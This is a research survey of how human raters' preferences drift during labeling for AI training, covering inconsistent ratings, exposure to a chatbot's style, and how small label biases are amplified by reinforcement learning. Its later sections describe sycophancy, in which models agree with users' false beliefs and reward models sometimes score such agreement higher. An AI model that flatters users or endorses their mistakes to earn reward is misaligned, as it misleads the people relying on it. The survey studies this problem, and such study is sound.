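The boundaries between segments were much more stable than the labels. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries, depending on the myth, and from 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The reader had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement on labels.

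Many of the label changes followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the reader tended to go through similar functions in each reading but start them one segment earlier or later. Shvets noticed this before designing the test for it, so the pattern needs to be checked on new data. It also isn't drift, since the shifts went both ways.

If raters of chatbot responses behave like the reader in this study, they may keep noticing the same things while changing what they call them. A rater might notice the same sentence in March and in June, but call it helpful confidence the first time and overclaiming the second. This is speculative, because the study covers only one reader and a very different kind of text. Its categories also had names but no definitions, so guidelines with clear definitions would probably produce steadier labels.

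### Can a made-up preference drift?

All of this assumes that raters have preferences that can change, an assumption Ghafouri and colleagues question. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion on it. Psychologists later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind.

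Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in the 44 PRISM cases mentioned earlier, in which someone had given identical content very different scores. They sorted the cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
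| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

The role model case is an example of construction in this sense. A neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which description occurs to the rater at the time.

The categories are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. The researchers put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the first category because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about such content. But a rater might care whether a greeting is friendly, or might have misunderstood the scale. The numbers also don't show how common these problems are, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences.

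Ratings were similarly unstable when the wording of a prompt changed. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a nearly identical request worded differently.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts, mostly because the remaining raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels toward leniency. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may be an artifact of the scale, because a rater who scores almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts show that the choice of raters strongly affects the labels, but they don't show that the stricter verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing these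 raters would produce a better reward model.

If a rater forms a new preference each time they are asked, one could argue that they have no lasting preference that could drift, even if they answer differently in week ten.

Even noisy answers can have an average that shifts over time. Suppose a rater has no settled view on whether a chatbot should give direct or balanced answers to personal questions. In the first two weeks, they pick the direct answer in 150 of 200 comparisons (75%). In weeks nine and ten, with similar prompts and responses, they pick it in 110 of 200 (55%). Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20 choices, so a gap of 40 is good evidence of a change, even though no single choice was predictable.

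Repeating one pair would reveal very little. A rater who stays at 75% gives the same answer twice 62.5% of the time, and a rater who has moved from 75% to 55% does so 52.5% of the time. Averages are more informative than single answers, as the figures from Zhang and colleagues also show. One person's overall score for the repeated idea would have had to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change, but the average change across all 63 people had a margin of error of only about 0.6 points.

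Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They agree that someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to giving the same treatment to answers that express no preference or that vary with wording or presentation order.

Ratings can drift even when raters have no settled preferences and construct them as they answer, though this is a good reason to be careful about what the drift means. If a rater scores greetings at random between 10 and 100 in March, and between 40 and 100 in June, the average rises from 55 to 70. The labels have changed even though the rater had no values on the subject to change. Constructed preferences may also be easier to shift back than settled ones. If a rater has become stricter about evasive answers because several recent prompts drew attention to evasiveness, a different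 mix of prompts may undo the change.

### A rater who turns against unsupported claims

Suppose in week six a rater starts to penalize responses that make confident, unsupported claims, such as a flat statement that a drug is safe during pregnancy. Until then, the rater usually preferred such responses to more cautious ones. The guidelines have not changed.

A rater may penalize unsupported claims more often because the model has begun to make more of them. Hidden repeats can rule that out, since a rater whose criteria have changed will also penalize unsupported claims in old responses that they once accepted.

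If the criteria have changed, the next step is to check the claims. The company could take 100 false and 100 true claims, all stated confidently and without support, and count how many the rater penalizes. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Period | False claims penalized | True claims penalized | Share of penalties that fell on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–5 | 20 | 5 | 80% |
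| From week 6, if the rater has learned to spot errors | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| From week 6, if the rater has come to dislike confidence | 60 | 45 | 57% |

The rater catches three times as many errors in both versions of week six, so telling learning from drift also requires looking at how the rater treats true claims. A rater who has learned to check facts will mostly leave true claims alone, while a rater who has come to dislike a confident tone will penalize many of them too.

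Label changes that go mostly in one direction can't distinguish drift from learning either, because learning can also go in one direction. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labeled texts for contradictions separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "no contradiction" to "contradiction". The researchers attribute this to contradictions being easy to miss at first. These changes were probably corrections, since one expert could point out a contradiction that the other had missed.

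Agreement with experts is a second kind of evidence. Suppose pharmacists, for example, judged the same responses without seeing the rater's labels. If the rater's labels had moved closer to theirs, that would be evidence of learning. The pharmacists' labels should all come from one short period, so that any drift in their judgments doesn't affect the comparison.

Agreement with other raters is much weaker evidence, because the same things may have influenced them all. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who wrote instructions for a language model to label data, found that participants' own labels became more alike when they saw the model's explanations, which could happen whether or not the explanations were right.

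Whether the change is drift or learning also depends on the company's guidelines. If they tell raters to penalize only false claims, the 45 penalties for true claims are mistakes, and the rater may have forgotten the rule or confused "unsupported" with "false". If the guidelines have always told raters to penalize any unsupported claim about medicine, true or not, those penalties are correct and the rater has learned to apply a rule they used to overlook. In that case, the relevant check is whether the response gave a source.

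### When there is no outside standard

Fact-checking can show that the rater now penalizes many true claims, but if the guidelines don't cover unsupported claims, it can't settle whether a chatbot should lose points for a true statement without a source. Some users want sources and others want a short answer, and experts may be just as divided. The same problem arises with humor, warmth, neutrality on political questions, and claims that nobody can check yet, such as forecasts.

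In these cases, evidence can show that a rater has changed and in which direction, but not that the change is an improvement. The rater's own sense of progress is unreliable. In *Prompting in the Dark*, 20 people without access to the correct labels repeatedly revised their instructions to a model. After four revisions, the model's labels were more accurate for nine of them, less accurate for ten and unchanged for one. The researchers could tell only because they had the correct labels, which don't exist for questions of taste.

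The company can still find out whether the new view is settled by showing the rater their own conflicting labels from weeks two and six, without the dates, and asking which they stand by and why. If the rater usually chooses the later label, gives similar reasons each time and labels similar pairs the same way in week ten, they probably have a real preference that they lacked at the start. Whether the model should learn that preference depends on how the company wants the product to behave. If the company adopts the preference, it can add it to the guidelines and check raters' later labels against them.

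## Does long exposure to a model's style change what raters reward?

A rater who compares 40 pairs of responses a day reads 4,000 responses in ten weeks, and most may come from versions of a single model. These responses often share a style, such as an opening compliment, a bulleted list, a few recurring words and a closing offer of further help. Reading so many of them might change the rater's taste even if the guidelines, the prompts and the rater's energy stay the same. In the formula for paired choices, this would be a change in the criterion weight on style.

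### Three predictions

Raters may come to like a model's style more as it becomes familiar, an example of what psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In 1968, Robert Zajonc showed people made-up words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each. They gave more favorable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Many later experiments found the same effect, but when Montoya, Horton and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in *A Re-examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (2017), they found that liking rises over the first exposures, levels off and then falls.

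Raters may also habituate to the style, responding to it less as it repeats. A compliment that pleased a rater in week one may have no effect by week five and irritate by week ten. If the curve for words and faces also held for writing style, a rater who had read 4,000 responses would probably be well past its peak. But the content changes with every response, which may slow the decline.

The third possibility is that raters' tastes don't change. An adult who has been reading for decades may have a preference for plain or elaborate writing that a few months of chatbot responses won't shift.

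Even a real change in a rater's taste may leave many preference labels unchanged. If both responses in a pair open with a compliment, a rater who has grown tired of compliments marks both down, and the effect cancels out. The change affects the label only when the responses differ in style, for example because one comes from an older version of the model.

### Liking, noticing, imitating and choosing

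Exposure could affect a rater in several ways, only some of which would change the labels. For example, a rater who has seen many responses that open with "Great question!" may like the phrase more or less than before. They may recognize it as typical of a chatbot without minding it, or start opening their own emails with it. They may also choose responses that contain it over responses that don't.

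A preference label records only which response a rater chose, and that choice need not follow from the rater tiring of a model's style or imitating it. A rater who is sick of "Great question!" may still choose the response that contains it because the rest of the answer is better. Imitation matters more directly when raters write or rewrite responses for training, as some raters in *CharacterFlywheel* did. If they have picked up the model's phrases, their rewrites will contain them.

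### A month with a warm or a plain chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on liking, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and tried to build a relationship with the user.

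The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal or political topics. After each conversation, they scored it from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

In the first session, raters scored the warm versions 11 points higher than the plain ones for being engaging. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Over those 19 sessions, ratings fell by about 3.2 points for the warm versions (0.17 per session) and rose by about 3.6 for the plain ones (0.19 per session), so slightly more than half of the change came from higher ratings for the plain versions.

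Habituation seems to fit the results for one style and mere exposure the results for the other. General leniency doesn't seem to fit, because it would have raised both groups' scores. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used to train AI overestimate how much people will approve of a relationship-seeking style in the long run.

The gap could also have shrunk from 11 points to about 4 without anyone's taste changing. Each participant used only one version, so they may have come to treat it as normal and judged each conversation against that standard, like the raters described earlier who score responses against the recent average. The gap would shrink by this amount if everyone's reference point moved about 62% of the way toward the version they were using.

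The two explanations lead to different predictions for side-by-side choices. Suppose new raters choose a warm response over an equally useful plain one 60% of the time. If the weight they give warmth falls by 62%, they will choose the warm response 54% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. If only their reference point has moved, that shift affects both responses equally, so they will still choose the warm one 60% of the time. The trial can't distinguish these cases because nobody compared two styles.

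The warm and plain versions scored about the same on helpfulness (a difference of 0.22 points), and that difference did not change significantly over the month. If raters of chatbot responses behave similarly, labels for helpfulness should be less prone to this kind of drift than labels for charm. In emotional conversations, however, helpfulness scores fell by 0.28 points per session, and they averaged 4.3 points lower than in political ones.

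People also didn't want less of the chatbot when they came to like it less. Participants with warm versions ended the month 5.8 points out of 100 more interested in future AI companionship than those with plain ones. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, judging by their sadness when conversations ended. These findings may not apply to labeling, since a preference rater has no relationship with the model to miss, but they do show that enjoyment ratings can be a poor guide to what people later choose.

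Participants had little exposure by the standards of paid labeling. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, which a full-time rater can exceed on the first day. But the participants spread that time over a month, and the spacing may matter as much as the total.

### Ratings that rise with use

In other trials, some ratings rose with use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of the effects of personalization (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third's had no personal information.

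Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time and rated it as more competent and more useful. Each of these scores rose by about 0.15 points per session, or roughly 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. The scores rose about as fast without personalization as with it, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to repeated exposure.

"Exposure" here means session number, since every group talked to a chatbot every day. Many things change between the first and fifth sessions. People learn what to ask, and better questions get better answers. Each day also had its own topic, and some topics may suit a chatbot better than others. Growing leniency is less likely to explain the rise, because ratings of the responses' appropriateness stayed flat.

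Users who learn what to ask would give higher ratings even if their taste stayed the same. That learning would have little effect on raters who read responses to other people's prompts, so the rise over five days may not occur in labeling.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and varied the chatbot's style. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and affirm their views. The researchers gave 1,364 Americans a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks.

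People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. It also grew among people who used the neutral version, but more slowly. Other ratings after each conversation, such as how good people felt, stayed flat or declined slightly.

These results conflict with the month-long trial, in which a combined score for feeling connected and understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and fell faster with the warm ones. The two trials used different models and asked somewhat different questions, and either difference could explain the conflict. Until the conflict is resolved, nobody can say in general whether people feel more or less understood by a chatbot as they get used to it.

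Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a choice experiment. Another 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it often said it understood them best.

This is good evidence that people choose a sycophantic style after a brief trial. It doesn't show whether they would still choose it after three weeks, because the long trial didn't measure choice of style and the people who made the choice had not taken part in it.

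### Choosing AI after using it

A third long trial did measure a choice before and after exposure, though not a choice between styles. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human.

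The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day for a month, but its preference hardly changed. This suggests that contact with a chatbot is not enough to make people want more of it. People who discussed personal problems may have learned that the chatbot was good at discussing them.

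Two shorter experiments in the same paper support this reading. After a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for the next conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. The people who talked to an AI also rated its emotional support about a point higher than they had expected to. Five minutes gives people little time to get used to a chatbot's style, but enough to correct a wrong guess about what it can do.

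Still, the personal group also saw far more of ChatGPT's sympathetic style, since about 43% of its conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with almost none in the non-personal group. Shi and colleagues found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI afterward. This correlation may not be causal, since people who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings.

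Paid raters could learn in the same way. A rater who finds that the model's long answers are usually accurate may begin to treat length as a sign of quality. The rater would then give this style feature more weight without enjoying long answers any more than before.

### The same people after two years

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered a far longer period. In November 2023, 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. The researchers brought back 530 of them in September 2025.

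The share of participants who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet when they saw the statements they had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues also sorted the stated preferences into themes and found that only one, requests for personalized guidance, had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

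This supports the prediction that tastes stay stable, but less strongly than the 92% suggests. Participants were looking at their own earlier words, which can anchor them just as a suggested answer can. Disagreeing would also have meant admitting that they had changed their minds. It would have been safer to ask people to write a new statement before showing them the old one.

Almost half of participants (46.8%) edited their statements when given the chance. The edits averaged about 121 characters, roughly a sentence. Kirk and colleagues describe them as small, but the original statements were only two to five sentences long.

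The statements may also have been too general to show a change in taste. Someone who asked for "clear and honest answers" in 2023 could endorse the same words in 2025 even if they had become much less tolerant of bulleted lists. The 530 people who returned may also be more consistent, or more interested in AI, than the 970 who did not.

People's stated wishes can also differ from what they choose. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the two for AI help with email. The correlation between stated and actual preferences was only 0.11 among people who were comfortable with AI and −0.55 among those who were uncomfortable with it, so the uncomfortable group tended to choose the opposite of what they said they wanted. Frequent AI users were not significantly better at predicting their own choices, so two years of practice may not have made the PRISM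 participants' statements more accurate.

*PRISM-X* does include choices between responses. The researchers used the 2023 ratings to train two new versions of a small Llama model, one on everyone's ratings together and one that also adapted to each person. In 2025, participants wrote a prompt and picked the best of four responses without knowing which model had written which. Two responses came from the new versions, one from the original Llama model, and one from a model given a written description of the user.

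| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on 2023 ratings, adapted to each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Model with a description of the user | 17.7% |

Models trained on what people rewarded in 2023 still won in 2025, even though the same people had used far more AI in between. This suggests that their tastes had not reversed.

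Part of their success came from length. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the original model. Every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of winning by 1.57, so 49 more would multiply them by about 1.25. The model trained on everyone's ratings had 1.31 times the original's odds, so length could account for most of its advantage. The model that adapted to each person had 1.46 times the original's odds, and a significant advantage remained after the researchers controlled for length.

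Participants also still rewarded sycophancy, so two years of growing use had evidently not turned people against it. A language model scored the responses for sycophancy from 1 to 10, and participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale for each additional point, with length and several other traits held constant.

The experiment can't show whether the preference for longer or more flattering responses became stronger or weaker, because nobody tested the new models on the same people in 2023. The choices are evidence against a reversal, but they don't rule out a gradual change in how much weight raters give each criterion.

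### When readers notice a model's favorite words

Habituation would probably show up first in features that readers easily recognize, such as the word "delve", which became a standing joke about chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether such words come from training on human feedback, and found a hint that readers turn against a word once they notice it.

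Researchers had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 scientific abstracts. One version had been trained on human preferences, along with other training, and the other had not. The first version used some words far more often. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4 to 125.

Next, they created 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair summarized the same study at about the same length, but one contained more of these words. They left out the most notorious ones, including "delve". They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices to analyze.

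Readers chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time. This preference is slight but statistically significant, and training on many thousands of labels could turn it into a strong tendency in the model. When the version with more of these words included "nuanced", however, readers chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs.

Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to readers and put them off, as "delve" appears to have done in earlier work. They hadn't planned this analysis and say it needs more data. Judging by the percentages, only about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word, so one or two unpopular abstracts could have lowered the average.

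Juzek and Ward also didn't test exposure. They compared words, and all the readers judged them in a single session. Linking the result to long exposure requires assuming that people who have read more chatbot text notice "nuanced" more quickly and are more likely to mark it down. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing heavy and light readers of such text.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares readers who differ in literary training rather than exposure to AI. Some had master's-level training in creative writing, and the rest were college-educated general readers. Both groups compared passages by expert human writers with passages by AI, without knowing which was which.

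When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (1 means no preference, and values above 1 favor the AI). General readers leaned toward the AI's writing, at 1.82. But when the researchers trained the AI further on a particular author's complete works, the trained readers also preferred its writing, at 1.87.

The trained readers therefore seem to have objected to the usual chatbot style rather than to AI writing in general. Results from one AI-text detection program were similar: it caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those from the AI with further training. People who can recognize a style may judge it more harshly, so a rater who learns to recognize it during a campaign might become harsher too. But the study didn't follow anyone over time, and the trained readers may always have preferred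 a different kind of prose.

Imitation is harder to connect to labeling. Juzek and Ward cite research showing that the favored words have spread quickly in scientific writing, but chatbots may have written much of that text. Speech is a better test because people usually produce it themselves, and Juzek and Ward also cite work by Yakura and colleagues that reports an influence on spoken language. A person who has picked up "delve" from a chatbot presumably doesn't find it irritating, so imitation and annoyance may affect different people, or the same people at different times.

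### Ratings on a public leaderboard

The largest public record of people's choices between model responses comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate each model's score from these votes. If a model's score changes while the model stays the same, voters' tastes may have changed.

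LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 and found that some models' scores had changed. It lists shifts in user preference as one possible cause among several. One of the main alternatives is a new interface, launched in late May, which let visitors continue a conversation after voting. The next two models then received the previous round's winning answer as part of the conversation.

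About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Google's Gemini models did worse in them, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. This suggests that the text a model had to continue from affected its performance, since a change in voters' taste would not explain the difference.

The prompts changed as well. Visitors seemed to ask more coding questions and harder ones, although LMArena had also replaced the model that sorts prompts into categories, which may explain some of the apparent change. The scores can also be misleading because LMArena fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measures all the others relative to it. If voters grew tired specifically of Mixtral's style, every other model's score would rise.

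Arena's style coefficients are more useful for detecting a change in taste. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how to estimate them by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(left response wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ·Z)

Here β is the strength of each model, Z describes how the two responses differ in style, and γ is the style coefficient. The features in Z are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, Z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so responses of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.33, while responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. The site puts the features on a common scale so it can compare their coefficients.

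The coefficient γ approximates the weight that voters as a group give to a criterion. Length had by far the largest coefficient in the analysis by Li and colleagues. γ should fall over time if voters are tiring of long, heavily formatted answers, and rise if they are growing fonder of them. LMArena found the coefficients "fairly stable".

That is the most direct evidence here on whether people give style more or less weight over time when choosing between model responses, and it suggests that their tastes are stable. But the voters change from week to week. The average could stay the same if experienced voters got bored with lists while newcomers who liked them joined. The coefficients also cover only length and formatting, not flattery, warmth or a model's favorite words.

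The style coefficients reflect more than voters' taste. Li and colleagues point out that a response that reasons step by step may be both longer and more accurate. If models became better at using length well, the length coefficient could rise even if voters cared no more about length itself.

### What this means for paid annotators

None of these studies followed professional annotators through a labeling campaign to see whether exposure to a model's style changed their choices. The trials that measured exposure used ordinary people talking to a chatbot about their own lives or opinions. Annotators usually read answers to other people's questions, and they have guidelines and a supervisor.

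Training and oversight may make annotators less susceptible to the influence of style. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from an online forum and tested how well the models' scores predicted three other sets of preferences. Adding information about the responses' length and formatting greatly improved predictions of Arena votes and GPT-4 labels. It made little difference for HelpSteer2, a dataset whose trained human annotators followed specific guidelines and had their work checked.

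Length and formatting seem to have influenced trained annotators less than Arena's visitors, though the two groups judged different responses. Wang and colleagues think strict quality control may be the reason. Guidelines that limit the influence of style at the start might also keep that influence from changing over time, but the study did not compare early and late labels from the same people.

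The reward-model tests in *CharacterFlywheel*, described earlier, suggest that raters' tastes did not reverse during three months of reading one company's chatbot. But that result is for the workforce as a whole, so it can't show whether individual raters had tired of particular habits of the model.

The case for exposure drift in paid labeling rests on several inferences. The month-long trial suggests that people enjoy a warm style less as it becomes familiar, but that result comes from scores for single conversations. Predicting a change in preference labels from it requires assuming that participants gave warmth less weight over time, and didn't just change the standard they compared it against. It also requires assuming that reading answers to other people's questions has the same effect as having the conversation oneself.

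The direction of any drift is also uncertain. Enjoyment of a warm style fell over a month, people's sense that a chatbot understood them rose in one trial and fell in another, and participants in *PRISM-X* still favored longer and more flattering responses after two years. Habituation is perhaps the better guess for a trait like warmth, because it has the strongest randomized evidence. Guidelines that tell annotators to ignore warmth should reduce the effect.

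If exposure changes what annotators reward, the effect could feed back into training, because their labels help determine the style of the next responses they read. A direct test would give experienced and new annotators the same pairs of responses in familiar and unfamiliar styles. A difference between the groups would suggest that exposure to the model's style was responsible only if it were larger for the familiar style, since experienced annotators have also learned the guidelines, become faster and improved at spotting errors.

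## How drifting judgments reach the trained model

A company fits its reward model to labels from many raters, so one rater's drift has little effect if other raters' drift cancels it out. The trained model is most at risk when many raters drift in the same direction, because training can turn a small shared change in the labels into a large change in the model's responses.

### What averaging removes

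Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses. One overrates long answers, another misses a factual mistake, and so on. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel, and their average is typically off by a tenth as much as a single rater (1/√100).

Shared errors cancel less. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, n raters carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

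effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between raters' errors is 0.05, 100 raters provide about as much information as 17 independent raters. Hiring 900 more would raise that to just under 20 independent raters, and the limit for any number of hires is 1/ρ, which is 20.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200. With an illustrative correlation of 0.1 within each group, these raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

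The formula gives the precision of the average, but a precise average can still be wrong. Hiring from more vendors helps if each vendor's staff drifts in its own direction, because the vendors' errors partly cancel. But if everyone's preference for long answers rises by three percentage points, the average will be three points too high no matter how many raters there are.

### Labels from raters under strain

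Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk build their untested hypothesis about strained raters on this kind of shared shift. A rater judges in some state s, such as calm or distressed, and may score the same response differently in each state. The labels then reflect an average over all the states in which people worked:

P(y1 over y2) = average over s of σ(r(x, y1 | s) − r(x, y2 | s))

The reward model has no information about which labels came from raters under strain, so it learns one set of scores from a mixture of preferences. In the simplest case, raters give a fraction f of the labels under strain, and strain changes their chance of picking a given response by δ. The overall chance of picking that response then changes by f × δ. For example, if 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain raises the chance from 50% to 65%, the overall chance becomes 53%. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce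 this shift if the share from strained raters stays the same.

The shift would depend on the topic. It might be close to zero for a question about tax forms and larger for a message about a bereavement. Raters might become distressed by the conversations they compare, or carry over distress from safety labeling they do for the same vendor.

The framework also implies that the more time raters have spent with distressing content, the more they would prefer responses that validate a user's feelings unconditionally. Models trained on their labels would then acknowledge feelings at once and delay practical advice, mainly in conversations about distress. Testing the prediction about raters requires records that only companies and their vendors hold. Outsiders can look for the pattern in a model's responses, but a company might have trained the model to respond that way on purpose.

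A standard test of the reward model could miss the problem. Developers usually check whether it predicts labels they kept out of training. If those labels come from the same strained raters, a model that has learned the bias will predict them well.

### How training amplifies a small bias

A three-point shift in the labels may become much larger in the model's responses. If the reward model fits a 53% preference exactly, it scores one response 0.12 higher than the other, since ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. Policy training then maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal result is:

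new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An advantage of 0.12 multiplies a response's odds by exp(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 if λ is 1 and about 3.3 if λ is 0.1. If the two responses were equally likely before training and λ is 0.1, a 53% preference among raters becomes a 77% share of the model's choices between the two.

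Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for when this happens. They apply it to sycophancy in a narrow sense, which is agreement with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. Then:

change in the share of agreeing responses = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses, so agreement becomes more common when agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/λ) than the rest. For a yes-or-no trait such as agreement, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average exp(r/λ) between responses with and without the trait, where p is the trait's starting share. That share can't change if the starting model always or never shows the trait. Suppose 10% of responses open with a compliment, and the reward model scores them 0.12 higher than otherwise similar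 responses. With λ at 0.1, their share rises to 27%.

When training pressure is weak, whether training makes the model agree more or less depends only on whether agreeing or correcting responses have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that difference to comparisons in which one response agrees and the other corrects. It depends on the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing response, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. If raters pick the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative. Weak training would then reduce agreement, even though raters favor it in most pairs.

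Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 responses to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others.

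This is good evidence that optimization can push a bias in either direction, but the biases came from finished reward models, and nobody measured whether the raters had drifted. Any drift would probably matter most on prompts where the two average rewards are nearly equal, because a small change in raters' criteria could then switch training from discouraging agreement to encouraging it.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward of agreeing responses just enough to stop agreement from increasing. They prove that, of the corrections that work, this one changes the trained policy least, but they have not tested it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. To use it against rater drift, a developer would have to know which trait raters had started to favor.

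### The case for a feedback loop

If raters come to reward a trait more, training makes that trait more common in the model's responses. Raters then see it more often, and their taste might shift further with each batch. This argument fails if any of its five premises is false.

Raters must read mostly the current policy's responses for its style to shift their taste. Many probably do, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists the need to collect labels on responses from the model in training among the main challenges with preference data. But a company can mix in responses from older versions, other companies' models or people, which would reduce raters' exposure to any one style. However, mixing also gives a change in taste more chances to affect labels, because it creates more pairs that differ in style.

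For the loop to strengthen drift, exposure to a trait must also increase the weight that raters give it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found in experiments with 1,401 participants that interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. The experiments did not cover preference labels, and the evidence on exposure to a chatbot's style is mixed. If raters get tired of a style, the loop corrects itself, because they mark the style down and the next policy uses it less.

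For drift to shift the average judgment, raters must change in the same direction. Shared guidelines, schedules and reading material make this plausible. But some raters may come to like bulleted lists while others tire of them, which could leave the average unchanged.

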